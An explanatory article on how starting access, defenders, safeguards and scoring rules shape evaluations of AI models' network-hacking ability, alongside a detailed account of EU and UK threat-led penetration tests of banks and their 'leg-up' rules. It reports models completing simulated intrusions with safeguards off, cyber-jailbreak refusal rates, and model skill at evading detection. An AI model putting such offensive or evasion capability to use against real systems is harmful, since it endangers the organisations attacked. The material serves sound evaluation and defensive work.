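# How starting access and test rules shape what AI hacking evaluations show

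## What does a test of AI hacking ability measure, and what is decided before it starts?

A test of AI hacking ability gives an AI model a computer system to attack and records how far the model gets. Governments, AI companies and security firms run such tests to judge what a model could do for a criminal or a hostile state. The result depends heavily on where the model starts. If testers start it outside a company's network, with access only to the systems the company exposes to the internet, they measure whether it can break in. If they start it on an employee's computer inside the network, they measure how much an intruder could do once inside. A model might fail the first test and take over the whole network in the second without either result being wrong.

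The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, had Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems "where access to a network has been gained". An outsider would still have to gain that access, and the 3-in-10 result does not measure how often the model could do so.

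### The stages of an attack

An attack on an organisation usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the attackers find out what systems the organisation runs and which of them they can reach. They then gain initial access, the first entry into the network from outside, for instance through a flaw in a public-facing server or with an employee's stolen password. This gives them a foothold inside the network, often just one machine or one ordinary user's account. From there they move to other machines ("lateral movement") and gain privileges by taking control of accounts with more rights, up to the administrator accounts that run the whole network. Finally they pursue their objective, such as copying out a database or shutting down equipment. The middle stages tend to repeat, because the attackers can search each new machine and may find another account to use.

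Each stage depends on the ones before it, so the chance of a complete attack is a product:

chance of success from outside = chance of initial access × chance of reaching the objective from the foothold won

Some tests start by giving the model a foothold inside the network, which security testers call an assumed breach. These tests measure only how often the model reaches its objective from that foothold. For example, if a model gets into 10% of networks and reaches the objective from 30% of its footholds, it completes 3% of its attacks from outside, but an assumed-breach test measures only the 30%. Multiplying the two rates works only if the foothold in the test resembles the one a real attacker would get. A real attacker may get into a forgotten server at the edge of the network that offers no route to the objective, while the testers may have picked a machine with good connections.

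A low rate of initial access protects any one company better than it protects companies in general. At a rate of 3%, an attacker who does not care which company he robs can try a hundred networks and expect to get into about three. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists this freedom to choose the victim among nine arguments scholars have made that attackers have the advantage.

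In his talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), Mahmoud Ghanem of the AI Security Institute said that the institute's simulated networks assumed initial access because attackers have many ways to get it, and because the institute wanted to know whether a model could turn that access into something more. That is a reasonable question, but this design doesn't measure how likely a model is to gain initial access itself.

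The order of the stages can also hide an ability. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, another of the AI Security Institute's simulations, which focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The model got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so the institute noted that the failure does not necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

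### Kinds of test

The simplest kind of test is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained hacking puzzle with a checkable answer. In the version Ghanem described, the model connects to a vulnerable server and has to find a string of text, the flag, hidden on it. (In tests on organisations, a flag is any agreed objective that the attacker must reach.) Grading takes no judgement because a program only has to compare two strings. But these puzzles leave out most of what makes a real intrusion slow. A typical one has a handful of Linux machines that can all connect to one another, with few false trails and no monitoring, so the model needs little reconnaissance and doesn't have to avoid detection. Competitors also post solutions to public puzzles online, so a model may have been trained on them.

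A cyber range is a simulated network built to be attacked. It can have several operating systems, firewalls between its parts, and clues in one place that matter only in another, so the model has to explore and backtrack. Its builders can check effects such as whether data left the network, not only whether the model found a string. They can also install monitoring, and Ghanem said he would probably want to check first whether a model can avoid it. When the AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview more than a year later, its ranges still had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm.

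In a penetration test, a hired firm or an organisation's own security staff attack an agreed list of the organisation's real systems for an agreed time, then report the weaknesses they managed to exploit. The defenders usually know about the test, so it gives little idea of whether they would notice a real attack. The testers may also stop once they have proved a weakness, without doing what an attacker would do next.

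A red-team exercise addresses that gap. The testers pursue an objective covertly, as a real attacker would, and the organisation learns how its defenders cope. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes attacks by red teams from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on two operators of critical infrastructure. The red teams gained control of the domain, the system that manages accounts across a network, at both operators, but only one operator's security staff detected and contained the initial intrusion. Most AI tests are scored by how far the attacker gets, and the two exercises had the same result by that measure. The main limitation of a red-team exercise is its narrow coverage, since the testers follow the few routes that serve their objective and ignore weaknesses elsewhere. Financial authorities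 oversee an especially strict form, the threat-led penetration test, in which a small control team at the bank manages the risks and any leg-up (access or information given to testers who are stuck) needs approval.

A test's label is a poor guide to its conditions, because what one firm calls a penetration test another may call a red-team exercise. Ghanem avoided "red teaming" altogether, calling it a "very ambiguous, overloaded term".

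### What the testers fix in advance

Every kind of test requires the following decisions before it starts. The last column shows whether each decision usually raises or lowers the score.

| Condition | What the testers decide | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Outside the network, or at a foothold inside it | A foothold raises the score, since the model skips initial access |
| Credentials | No account, an ordinary user's, or an administrator's | More rights raise it |
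| Information | Only the target's name, or also maps of the network, source code or hints | More information raises it |
| State of the target | How up to date the systems are, which security controls they have, and whether the builders planted a way in | Weak controls and a planted route raise it |
| Defenders | Nobody, automatic monitoring, or people or AI agents who respond | Their absence raises it |
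| Rules of engagement | Which systems the model may attack, by what means and for how long | Limits lower it |
| Budget and tools | How much text the model may process, how many attempts it gets, and with what software | A small budget or poor tools lower it |
| Safeguards | Whether the refusals, filters and monitoring of the public version are on | Safeguards lower it |
| Definition of success | The whole objective, or a share of the steps, flags or machines | Partial credit raises it |

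The cleanest way to measure any of these effects is to change one condition and keep the rest the same. The US Department of Energy's Stormbreaker tool lets users vary a model's instructions, tools or environment and see what difference each makes. Published comparisons of this kind are less common than single scores.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested how defenders change an AI agent's hacking results. They gave the agent an entry point and a set of objectives, then ran it on the same networks with and without AI agents defending them. On one network of 6 machines and another of 30, the attacker captured every flag when nobody was defending and none against the best defence. Another evaluator's results suggest that part of the difference might come from evasion, meaning avoiding detection, which an undefended network does not test. In *Assessing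 GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular scored an OpenAI model on separate skills. The model was weakest at evasion, where it averaged 52%, compared with 100% on simulated network attacks.

The definition of success can change a score just as much, even when the model does exactly the same thing. In ten runs on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview finished the whole attack 30% of the time but completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports a success rate of 41–100% for the attacker on undefended networks, but the two ends of that range are hardly comparable. The 41% is the share of flags captured in 60-minute sessions, whereas some of the 100% results count machines taken over in sessions with no time limit.

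Whether the target has a planted route affects how to interpret failures as well as successes. When the builders have planted one, they know that the task is solvable, so a failure points to a limit in the model or its budget. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a newer range, Zero Energy, with stronger controls than The Last Ones and no planted route. A success there is more impressive because the model found a way in that nobody had planted, but a failure is harder to interpret because there may have been no route to find.

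Unlike the other conditions, safeguards are part of the product rather than the target. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its refusals, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. With safeguards disabled, Astra solved Zero Energy and Sol did not. A test with safeguards on, as in public use, could rank Sol higher because Astra refuses more often.

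### Reading a success rate

A success rate depends on all these settings. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the test has shown that rate only for the starting position, information, target and budget it used, with nobody defending the target. Anyone who repeats the number without the settings claims more than the test showed.

A foothold inside the network raises a model's score, but the score is still an accurate record of what happened. The foothold inflates a claim based on that score only if the claim treats the model as having started outside and the model would have scored lower from there. Similarly, a condition that lowers the score deflates a claim that ignores it. Whether a condition inflates anything therefore depends on the claim. Lohn points out that insiders can do great damage with little technical skill because of the access they already have. If the claim is about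 what a disgruntled employee could do with a model's help, starting inside the network is the right setting and inflates nothing.

The same score can be too high for one reason and too low for another. The 3 in 10 on The Last Ones came from a network without defenders, so it overstates what the model would do against a company that watches its systems. The runs were also limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The AI Security Institute found that the model was still improving as it neared that limit and expected more progress beyond it, so the score is too low for an attacker who can pay for more tokens. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out, and readers cannot correct for them just by looking at the score. The institute acknowledges in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it may generally underestimate the upper limit of what models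 can do.

News coverage of Zero Energy shows how a score can seem to mean more than it does when the test conditions are left out. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, contains none of the conditions, though the article's summary mentions that the safeguards were off. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), five hours was roughly the time of the quickest run, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute's paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states the safeguards condition in its abstract. Both news articles are based on the same result, but a reader who saw only Constantin's headline could easily conclude that the public version of the model can break into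 a real company's network in five hours.

Some claims about hacking ability include their own conditions. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. This definition specifies how much human help and instruction the model may have, but not whether anybody is defending the target or how many security controls make a target "hardened". The meaning of "hardened" matters in practice. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets, while the same model beat the stronger controls of Zero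 Energy in every completed run.

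## How do financial authorities test banks, and how do they treat help given to the attackers?

In a threat-led penetration test, hired testers secretly attack a bank's live systems while a financial authority oversees the work. The testers have a few months to do what a criminal group might spend a year or two on, so they sometimes get stuck. The bank may then help them past the obstacle so that they can test what lies behind it. European authorities have written rules on what help the bank may give, who must agree to it and where the testers must record it. Readers can use these records to separate what the testers achieved themselves from what the bank gave them.

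### From CBEST to binding EU rules

The British programme, CBEST, dates from 2014. The *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024), a summary of findings from the Bank of England and the UK's other financial regulators, explains that CBEST testers attack a bank's live systems to make the test as accurate as possible. The Netherlands started a similar programme, TIBER (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), in February 2016. Hielkema and Kleijmeer attribute the programme largely to the willingness of Dutch institutions and authorities to test their resilience in practice and share what they learned. In May 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU, a common framework that other countries could adopt. By April 2023 the EU had passed 100 TIBER tests, according to the ECB's *More than 100 TIBER tests conducted* (2023).

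The EU has since made these tests compulsory for its most important financial firms through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) notes that large banks must undergo one at least every three years. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), cover large banks, the biggest payment firms, trading venues and insurers, and the institutions that clear and settle securities trades. An authority can exempt a firm whose importance and risks do not justify a test.

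The ECB published a revised TIBER-EU on 11 February 2025 to match the new law, according to the MFSA's *TIBER MT and DORA TLPT MT National Implementation Document* (2025), the Maltese regulator's guide to both. The changes listed in A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS* include making a joint exercise between testers and defenders mandatory and renaming the "White Team" the "Control Team".

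Banks in the EU therefore work from both the regulation, which is binding, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) and its accompanying guidance, which explain how to carry it out. The framework and guidance also contain several rules about help for the testers that the regulation leaves out. Hong Kong has a comparable programme called iCAST, and Singapore's banking industry has guidelines called AASE.

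### Who takes part

The bank runs the test through its control team, which it keeps as small as possible. The team usually includes a senior executive and people who know the bank's systems well, and its leader needs the authority to stop the test. The control team does not tell the defenders, or blue team, about the test. According to the regulation, security staff who knew about a test would probably be more alert than usual, which would change the result.

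An outside threat intelligence provider researches who might attack the bank and how, and outside testers (the red team) then carry out the attack. The regulation sets minimum qualifications for both, because a careless tester could damage a working bank. A team of outside testers needs a manager with at least five years of experience and at least two more members with two years each, and their company must supply five references.

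The largest banks must hire outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority agrees, but the ECB warns that internal testers already know what the firm's monitoring can detect. They therefore start with useful inside information that nobody has to approve as a leg-up.

The authority assigns a test manager and at least one alternate to each test. They approve the main documents, attend regular progress meetings and can refuse to recognise the test if the bank has not followed the rules. The regulation encourages authorities not to let these people supervise the bank during the test.

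### Choosing targets and scenarios

A test starts when the authority notifies the bank. The bank then has six months to submit a scope document, which lists its critical or important functions and the computer systems that support them. A function is critical or important if its failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. The ECB considers ten such functions enough for one test. For each system in scope, the control team sets at least one flag, such as compromising the system's confidentiality or availability. The bank's board approves the document before the authority does.

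The scope limits what the testers try to reach much more than how they get there. They may enter through any part of the bank's computer infrastructure and move on from there, so they can use a neglected office system to reach a well-protected payment system. They still need permission before bringing in systems outside the agreed scope.

Next, the threat intelligence provider spends about four weeks finding out what a real attacker could learn about the bank. Its report covers things like leaked staff passwords, vulnerable software visible from outside, and information that employees have posted online or criminals are selling. It also profiles the groups most likely to attack. The provider uses these findings to propose attack scenarios, and the control team leader selects at least three. Together, the scenarios in the report must include attacks on the availability of a service, the integrity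 of data and the confidentiality of information.

At most one of the three scenarios, which the ECB calls scenario-X, may depart from known threats. Testers can use it to try methods that nobody has yet used against banks but that the intelligence provider expects in future, or to test a scenario that matters to the bank for some other reason. If the planners have not included a scenario-X, the testers can turn one of the existing scenarios into one during the attack, if the control team and the test manager agree. Without a scenario-X, a test based on intelligence about past attacks could miss a new kind of attack.

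The testers then write a plan, which usually takes two to three weeks. It lists the methods they may and may not use, including the ethical limits on deceiving staff, and describes the route they expect to take to each flag. They must also state where they might get stuck and what help they would want. The control team and the authority must approve the plan before the attack begins.

### Twelve weeks of covert attack

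The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The ECB divides each scenario into three phases: gaining initial access ("in"), moving through the network ("through"), and pursuing the flags and then withdrawing ("out"). The testers can run the scenarios at the same time or one after another, but they have to complete all three phases of each. If they fail to get in, they can't carry out the other two phases unless somebody gives them access.

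The testers can depart from the plan as they go, and the ECB expects them to look for another route when one fails, as an advanced attacker would. They report to the control team and the test manager at least once a week, and the ECB also recommends daily meetings.

Because the systems are live, a mistake could crash a payment service or destroy customer data. The control team has to assess such risks before the attack, keep reviewing them during it, and check that the bank can restore its systems from backups. The regulation forbids testers to destroy equipment without authorisation, change data in an uncontrolled way or deliberately interrupt a critical function. The ECB says the contracts should also forbid acts such as blackmail, threats and bribery of employees. To capture a flag in a live system, testers therefore usually have to show that they could cause a harm, such as shutting down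 a critical function, without deliberately causing it.

The control team must also be able to tell the test from a real attack happening at the same time. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) therefore asks the testers to give the control team a list of the servers, internet domains and other identifiable items they will use, as far as they know them in advance. If the blue team finds something that is not on the list, the bank may have a real intruder.

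Defenders who notice the testers will probably treat them as criminals. The test is partly meant to measure how defenders respond, so the control team should let the response continue unless it would harm the business or involve outsiders. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) gives the examples of defenders being about to switch off critical servers or filing a police report. In such cases, the leader of the control team should pause the test and deal with the problem while revealing as little as possible.

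The attack can also continue after the testers are detected. The control team can propose ways of continuing in secret, and the test manager decides whether to accept them. If nothing else works, the testers and the blue team may continue together in what the regulation calls a limited purple teaming exercise. In one version, "catch-and-release", the blue team catches the testers and then lets them resume their attack, a second chance that a real intruder would not get. The regulation does not count it as a leg-up, but the bank must list it in its summary of the test, with the conditions that applied.

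### Replay, repairs and attestation

Once the attack is over, the control team tells the defenders about it. The testers have four weeks to write their report. The defenders use it to write their own, which lists what they detected at each step of the attack, with the matching log entries. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two sides replay it together. The ECB suggests that they also discuss what the testers could have done with more time and resources.

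They then hold a purple teaming exercise, in which they can examine alternative scenarios and anything the testers could not try during the attack. The bank writes a summary for the authority and a remediation plan that gives the cause of each weakness, the proposed repair and the people responsible for it. Finally, the authority issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test according to the rules.

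The whole process takes 60 to 63 weeks, according to the estimates the ECB gives control teams: 24 weeks for preparation, 4 to 6 for intelligence, 14 to 15 for planning and attack, and 18 for closure. The control team's leader can expect to spend 10 to 30 hours a week on the test during the attack.

### What counts as a leg-up

The regulation defines a leg-up as assistance or information that the control team gives the testers so they can continue along an attack path. The testers must be unable to advance on their own, including for lack of time or resources, and there must be no other reasonable alternative.

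Leg-ups are broadly of two kinds. An information leg-up is a fact the testers have not found out themselves, such as the network address of a target system. An access leg-up is entry to a system or internal network they have not broken into. If the bank gives them an access leg-up because they could not get in from outside, the rest of the scenario is an assumed breach.

The main argument for leg-ups is that testers work under limits that criminals don't have. The Norwegian security company mnemonic, which carries out TIBER tests, writes in *Leg-ups in TIBER testing* that an advanced attacker has six months to two years, while testers have four to six weeks per scenario. Testers also have smaller budgets and must obey the law. For example, they would not trick an employee with a false message about a death, though a criminal might. They must also avoid actions that could damage the bank or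 expose the test.

Without leg-ups, a bank could look safe because its testers ran out of time, and it would learn nothing about the systems beyond the point where they stopped. If testers spent ten weeks of a twelve-week test failing to get in, they would have two weeks left and would know nothing about how well the bank detects an intruder. Giving them a foothold then, or preferably earlier, makes the remaining time useful.

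The ECB accepts the limits on testers as a reason for a leg-up, but it also allows one when the testers are stuck "because the entity has been successful in protecting itself". The leg-up then takes the testers past defences that have worked. This makes sense if the purpose is to learn about the next line of defence, since even a good outer defence may fail one day. As a result, the testers may reach every flag even though an outsider would have almost no chance of gaining initial access.

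A bank can still learn more from a scenario with an access leg-up than from one that starts from a foothold, because the testers first tried to get in and their report records that they failed. A test that gives the attacker a foothold from the beginning, as the AI Security Institute's simulated networks do, produces no such record. However, one failed attempt by one team is weak evidence about the chance of initial access, and it applies only to the time the team had, so failing to get in for three weeks is little evidence of what a group could do in a year.

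### Who has to agree

The testers normally propose leg-ups in their plan, before the attack starts. The regulation requires the plan to describe the possible leg-ups for each attack path, with deadlines for providing them. The ECB wants the plan to state what each leg-up involves, who is responsible for granting it and by when. By approving the plan, the control team and the authority agree in principle to the leg-ups in it. The control team must provide them promptly when the testers need them.

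If the testers need a leg-up that nobody foresaw, both the control team and the test manager have to approve it. Requiring both approvals is a useful safeguard because the testers might ask for help too early to reach more flags, and a bank that wanted to look secure might withhold it. The ECB tells control teams to have leg-ups ready and not to delay the test unduly.

Agreeing on deadlines in advance also reduces the room for argument. If the plan gives the testers two weeks to find a way in, everyone knows when they may ask for a foothold. But the deadline affects the result, because testers with a two-week limit will need more leg-ups than equally good testers with a six-week limit, and the regulation doesn't specify how long the limit should be.

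Under the ECB's framework, nobody should propose giving the testers direct access to the flags or disabling security controls. Handing over a flag would make it meaningless as an objective, and disabling a control would stop the test from examining the bank's actual defences. The regulation does not contain these exclusions, and its definition of a leg-up is broad enough to include both kinds of help.

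### Three leg-ups from one test

The framework refers readers to the Control Team Guidance for more on leg-ups, but the guidance contains no examples. mnemonic's account gives three, all from one recent test. The company sells such tests and has an interest in showing that its leg-ups were reasonable, but it is open about how far it stretched the idea of a leg-up.

The testers first asked the control team where their target was on the network, because it was a custom-built application about which they could find almost nothing. They had to search for themselves before getting an answer, since searching leaves traces that give the defenders a chance to notice the testers. The testers later concluded that with more time they could have found most of the information on their own.

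In the second case, the testers controlled a server that administrators used only occasionally. They needed one of these administrators to log in but did not have time to wait. The control team arranged for another administrator with the same rights to log in, and the testers then had to take over that person's access themselves. mnemonic preferred this to receiving a password because it left the same traces as a real takeover. The company classes this help as an "assistance" leg-up, a third kind that the regulation does not distinguish.

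The third leg-up gave the testers the most help. They were imitating a group that breaks in through public-facing servers, but weeks of attempts on the bank's few relevant servers had failed. They asked for information and received some, but it did not help. The authority then let the control team install a foothold on a server for them, and they completed the entire scenario from there. mnemonic admits that this is about as much help as it is willing to see given. It argues that the group had broken into such servers before and that the bank learned more from the rest of the scenario than it would have from further failed attempts.

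That argument is good for explaining what the bank can learn, but the scenario is weaker evidence of what the group could do to this bank. The group's past successes were against other organisations, and the only direct evidence about this bank's public-facing servers was that skilled testers had failed to break in.

mnemonic draws a general rule from its experience: give the smallest leg-up that gets the scenario moving. Information comes first, then assistance, and access only if neither is enough. It also keeps the leg-ups of different scenarios apart, so testers who receive an account in one scenario may not use it directly in another. Otherwise a single leg-up could make several independent attacks look easier than they were.

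For mnemonic, whether help is fair also depends on why the attackers are stuck. If a phishing campaign fails because few employees click on the message, mnemonic considers it fair for a member of the control team to click as a victim would, but not if the bank's security controls blocked the message. This is stricter than the ECB's rule, which allows leg-ups after a successful defence.

### Information given in advance

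A bank can also help before the attack starts. The ECB advises the bank to give the intelligence provider an overview of each system in scope, its assessment of the threats it faces and examples of recent attacks. The bank may also give the testers further details about the people, processes and systems in the scenarios. Testers call this a "grey box" test, unlike a "black box" test, in which they have to find out everything themselves.

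The ECB considers it fair to give the intelligence provider information if it is clear that an advanced attacker could have obtained it with more time and without legal or ethical limits. A description of an internal payment system would usually qualify, since a criminal could bribe an employee for it or spend months inside the network. mnemonic applies much the same test to leg-ups during the attack. Each time it requests one, it explains to the authority why a real attacker could reasonably have obtained the same thing.

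The weakness of this test is that it allows any help an attacker could obtain, however unlikely they would be to succeed. A sufficiently patient and ruthless attacker could obtain almost anything, including an administrator's password, and the ECB sets no limit on how much extra time to assume. If only one group in a hundred would manage to get a document, the bank may still give it to the testers, who then proceed as though every group had it.

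This matters little to the bank, because it wants to find weaknesses and, in the ECB's experience, banks gain more from a test when they share more information. But anyone estimating how often such an attack would succeed would have to multiply the test result by the chance that an attacker gets that information, which nobody has measured.

### What the testers must write down

The regulation's annexes specify what each document must contain. The entries that bear on flags, access and help are as follows.

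| Document | Author | What it must contain on flags, access and help |
|---|---|---|
| Scope document | Bank | Functions and systems in scope, with preliminary flags |
| Test plan | Testers | Permitted and forbidden methods, flags, expected attack paths, possible leg-ups with deadlines, any extra information the testers need |
| Testers' report | Testers | Flags reached and not reached, successful and failed attack paths, departures from the plan, leg-ups granted |
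| Defenders' report | Blue team | Detected actions for each step of the attack, with log entries |
| Summary | Bank | Flags captured and not captured, detections, leg-ups used, any purple teaming during the attack |
| Attestation | Authority | Dates, functions tested, length of the attack, whether internal testers took part |

The requirement to report failures is as important as the one to report leg-ups, because a reader who sees only the captured flags can't tell whether the testers captured three out of three or three out of ten. The list of failed attack paths also shows which defences held, often just before the bank granted a leg-up.

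The annexes require a list of leg-ups but do not explicitly require the testers to state which flags depended on them, so a reader has to work that out from the description of the attack. Some parties go further. In the template in its *TLPT/TIBER Test Summary Report* (2026), the Dutch central bank, DNB, asks the tested bank to explain when and why the attack departed from the plan, and gives a leg-up as one example. mnemonic gives every leg-up a code and records its type, the reason for it, what it compensates for and the condition that had to be met first. Its final report places each leg-up in the scenario's timeline, so the reader can see which steps came before the help and which came after.

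The attestation does not have to mention leg-ups. An authority in another country that received only the attestation would learn how many days the attack lasted but not whether the testers broke in without help. Where authorities have agreed to share results, the ECB therefore has the bank send the summary and the remediation plan with the attestation.

### Why there is no pass or fail

The attestation certifies that the bank ran the test properly, not that the bank is secure. A bank whose testers captured every flag can receive the same attestation as one whose testers captured none. The ECB says a test has no pass or fail result and describes it as a snapshot, not a comprehensive assessment. Like other red-team exercises, the test covers only a few attack routes.

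A grade would also make leg-ups hard to manage. If a bank failed whenever the testers reached a flag, it would have a reason to refuse them help, and the authority would have to decide how much to count a flag reached from a foothold the bank gave them. Without a grade, the bank can help the testers continue without risking a failing result.

The bank can still lose its attestation, for instance if the control team warns the defenders or the test manager finds strong signs of foul play. The bank must also produce a plan to fix the weaknesses, and its supervisor may follow up on that plan.

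### What the published results show

The public sees very little of this, because a detailed report would help attackers target the bank. In Britain, regulators shared CBEST results only with participating firms until 2023, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). They now publish a yearly summary that names no firms.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) draws on 13 assessments of banks, insurers and other financial firms. It counts 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. A tactic is a step in an attack, such as stealing a password or moving to another machine. The simulated attackers often got in through targeted phishing or a compromised supplier. Once inside, they benefited from familiar weaknesses: unpatched systems, passwords in unprotected files, accounts with too many rights and networks with too few internal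 barriers.

The defenders' results were mixed at best. In 2025 the regulators found monitoring that was too poorly tuned to catch attacks early. The 2024 summary describes firms that detected the testers but failed to contain them. Some also had no separate emergency communication channel, so an attacker already inside their systems could watch the defenders coordinate their response.

These findings are good evidence that skilled testers can exploit ordinary weaknesses in well-funded institutions, but they do not show how often an outsider would succeed. The figure of 469 comes without a count of failed attempts, and neither summary gives the number of flags captured or the share of tests in which the testers got in unaided. The simulated attackers in 2025 also included malicious insiders, who would presumably start with an employee's access, and the count does not separate their successes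 from those of attackers who started outside.

Neither summary reports how often testers needed a leg-up. mnemonic says its testers asked for information "numerous times", which is suggestive, but that is one test by one company. EU authorities could count the leg-ups in their own tests, because every bank has to list them in the summary it sends to the authorities. They could publish, without identifying any bank, how many tests needed help with initial access.

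## How much does starting inside the network change the result?

Starting a model inside the network may barely change its success rate or may raise it many times over, depending on how hard the network is to break into. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) first two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, start after initial access, so neither measures that difficulty.

### The two ranges

The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the model starts without credentials. It has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. The weaknesses are common in real companies. In its report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists unpatched software,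 configuration mistakes and reused credentials.

The attack begins with reconnaissance of a network to which the model already has access. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the ranges as attack chains that "begin at the point of initial network access". The two bodies also point out that The Last Ones was deliberately built with an attack path, whereas a foothold in a real network may lead nowhere.

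Cooling Tower, the simulated attack on an industrial control system, has only seven steps but took models longer to solve. GPT-5.5 got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office systems, as the first version of Claude Mythos Preview had. Builders decide what counts as a step, so step counts from different ranges can't be compared.

### Results in 2026

Mythos Preview's score of 3 in 10 on The Last Ones in April 2026 came from an early version of the model. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

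| Model | The Last Ones: full solves | The Last Ones: average steps, of 32 | Cooling Tower: full solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1, 2 or 3 of 10 | About 22 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | – |

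Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For comparison, UK AISI and CAISI report an average of 28.5 steps for the strongest US models.

GPT-5.5 has three different published results. OpenAI's report on the model gives 1 of 10. The Decoder, citing AISI, gives 2 of 10, as does OpenAI's later report on GPT-5.6. AISI's article on the newer Mythos checkpoint gives 3 of 10. None of these sources explains the difference, but AISI may have tested more than one version, since OpenAI had supplied both a version close to the public release and one that refused fewer requests. The 3 of 10 may also belong to a specialised version, because a chart description in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* labels one line "GPT-5.5-Cyber".

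Ten attempts are too few to distinguish these results, so the disagreement matters less than it seems to. A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed in 1, 2 or 3 of 10 attempts about 77% of the time. It is reasonable to say GPT-5.5 solved the range in 10–30% of attempts.

The improvement in Mythos Preview could also be due to chance. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, the newer one would still beat the older one by three or more solves in about one in eight comparisons. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which the older one never had, and that makes a real improvement more likely.

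Average steps completed and full solves can each show differences that the other misses. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 completed about the same number of steps on average, but only Kimi K3 ever finished. An average also gives little indication of why a model stopped. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from such results whether a model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan.

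GPT-5.6 Sol's results on another range, Doing Life, show how much the share of steps completed can differ from the rate of full solves. AISI considers this range about as difficult as The Last Ones, though all its machines have antivirus software and its older protocols are switched off. Sol reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts but never finished the range. Those three attempts completed 91% of the steps, yet they count as failures when only full solves are measured. Which measure matters more depends on whether the attacker needs the final objective or would be content with what he can steal along the way.

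### What the starting point skips

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes detailed accounts of some of its red-team exercises, including the attempts to get in. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test of a critical infrastructure organisation that lasted about three months. The team began with no inside knowledge. It researched the organisation and sent tailored phishing emails to 13 employees, one of whom ran the malicious files. The phishing failed because a security control that the team had not known about blocked the files.

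The team then searched the organisation's internet-facing systems and found a web shell, a small program on a web server that lets whoever finds it run commands there. The shell was probably left over from an earlier vulnerability disclosure programme, in which outsiders look for flaws and report them. The organisation's defenders did not know it was there. They had reported a flaw in the same part of the network, but nobody had fixed it.

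Once inside, the team spread to several servers within a week. After about two weeks it controlled the organisation's Windows domain. A test that started with the web shell would have recorded this progress but not the failed phishing campaign.

The team also had difficulty inside the network. The defenders removed it from most of the machines it had taken, leaving it with four. The team and its contacts at the organisation then agreed that the defenders would only watch from then on, so that the test could continue. This resembles the "catch-and-release" arrangement in European bank tests. The contacts also told the team which parts of the network held the most sensitive systems. Even with this help, the team never reached the network that held the industrial equipment.

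Although the phishing failed, CISA judged that the web shell and the unpatched flaw allowed easy initial access. The team had tried a harder route first. A model that gave up after one failed approach would have scored zero, even though it might have got in quickly if it had kept looking.

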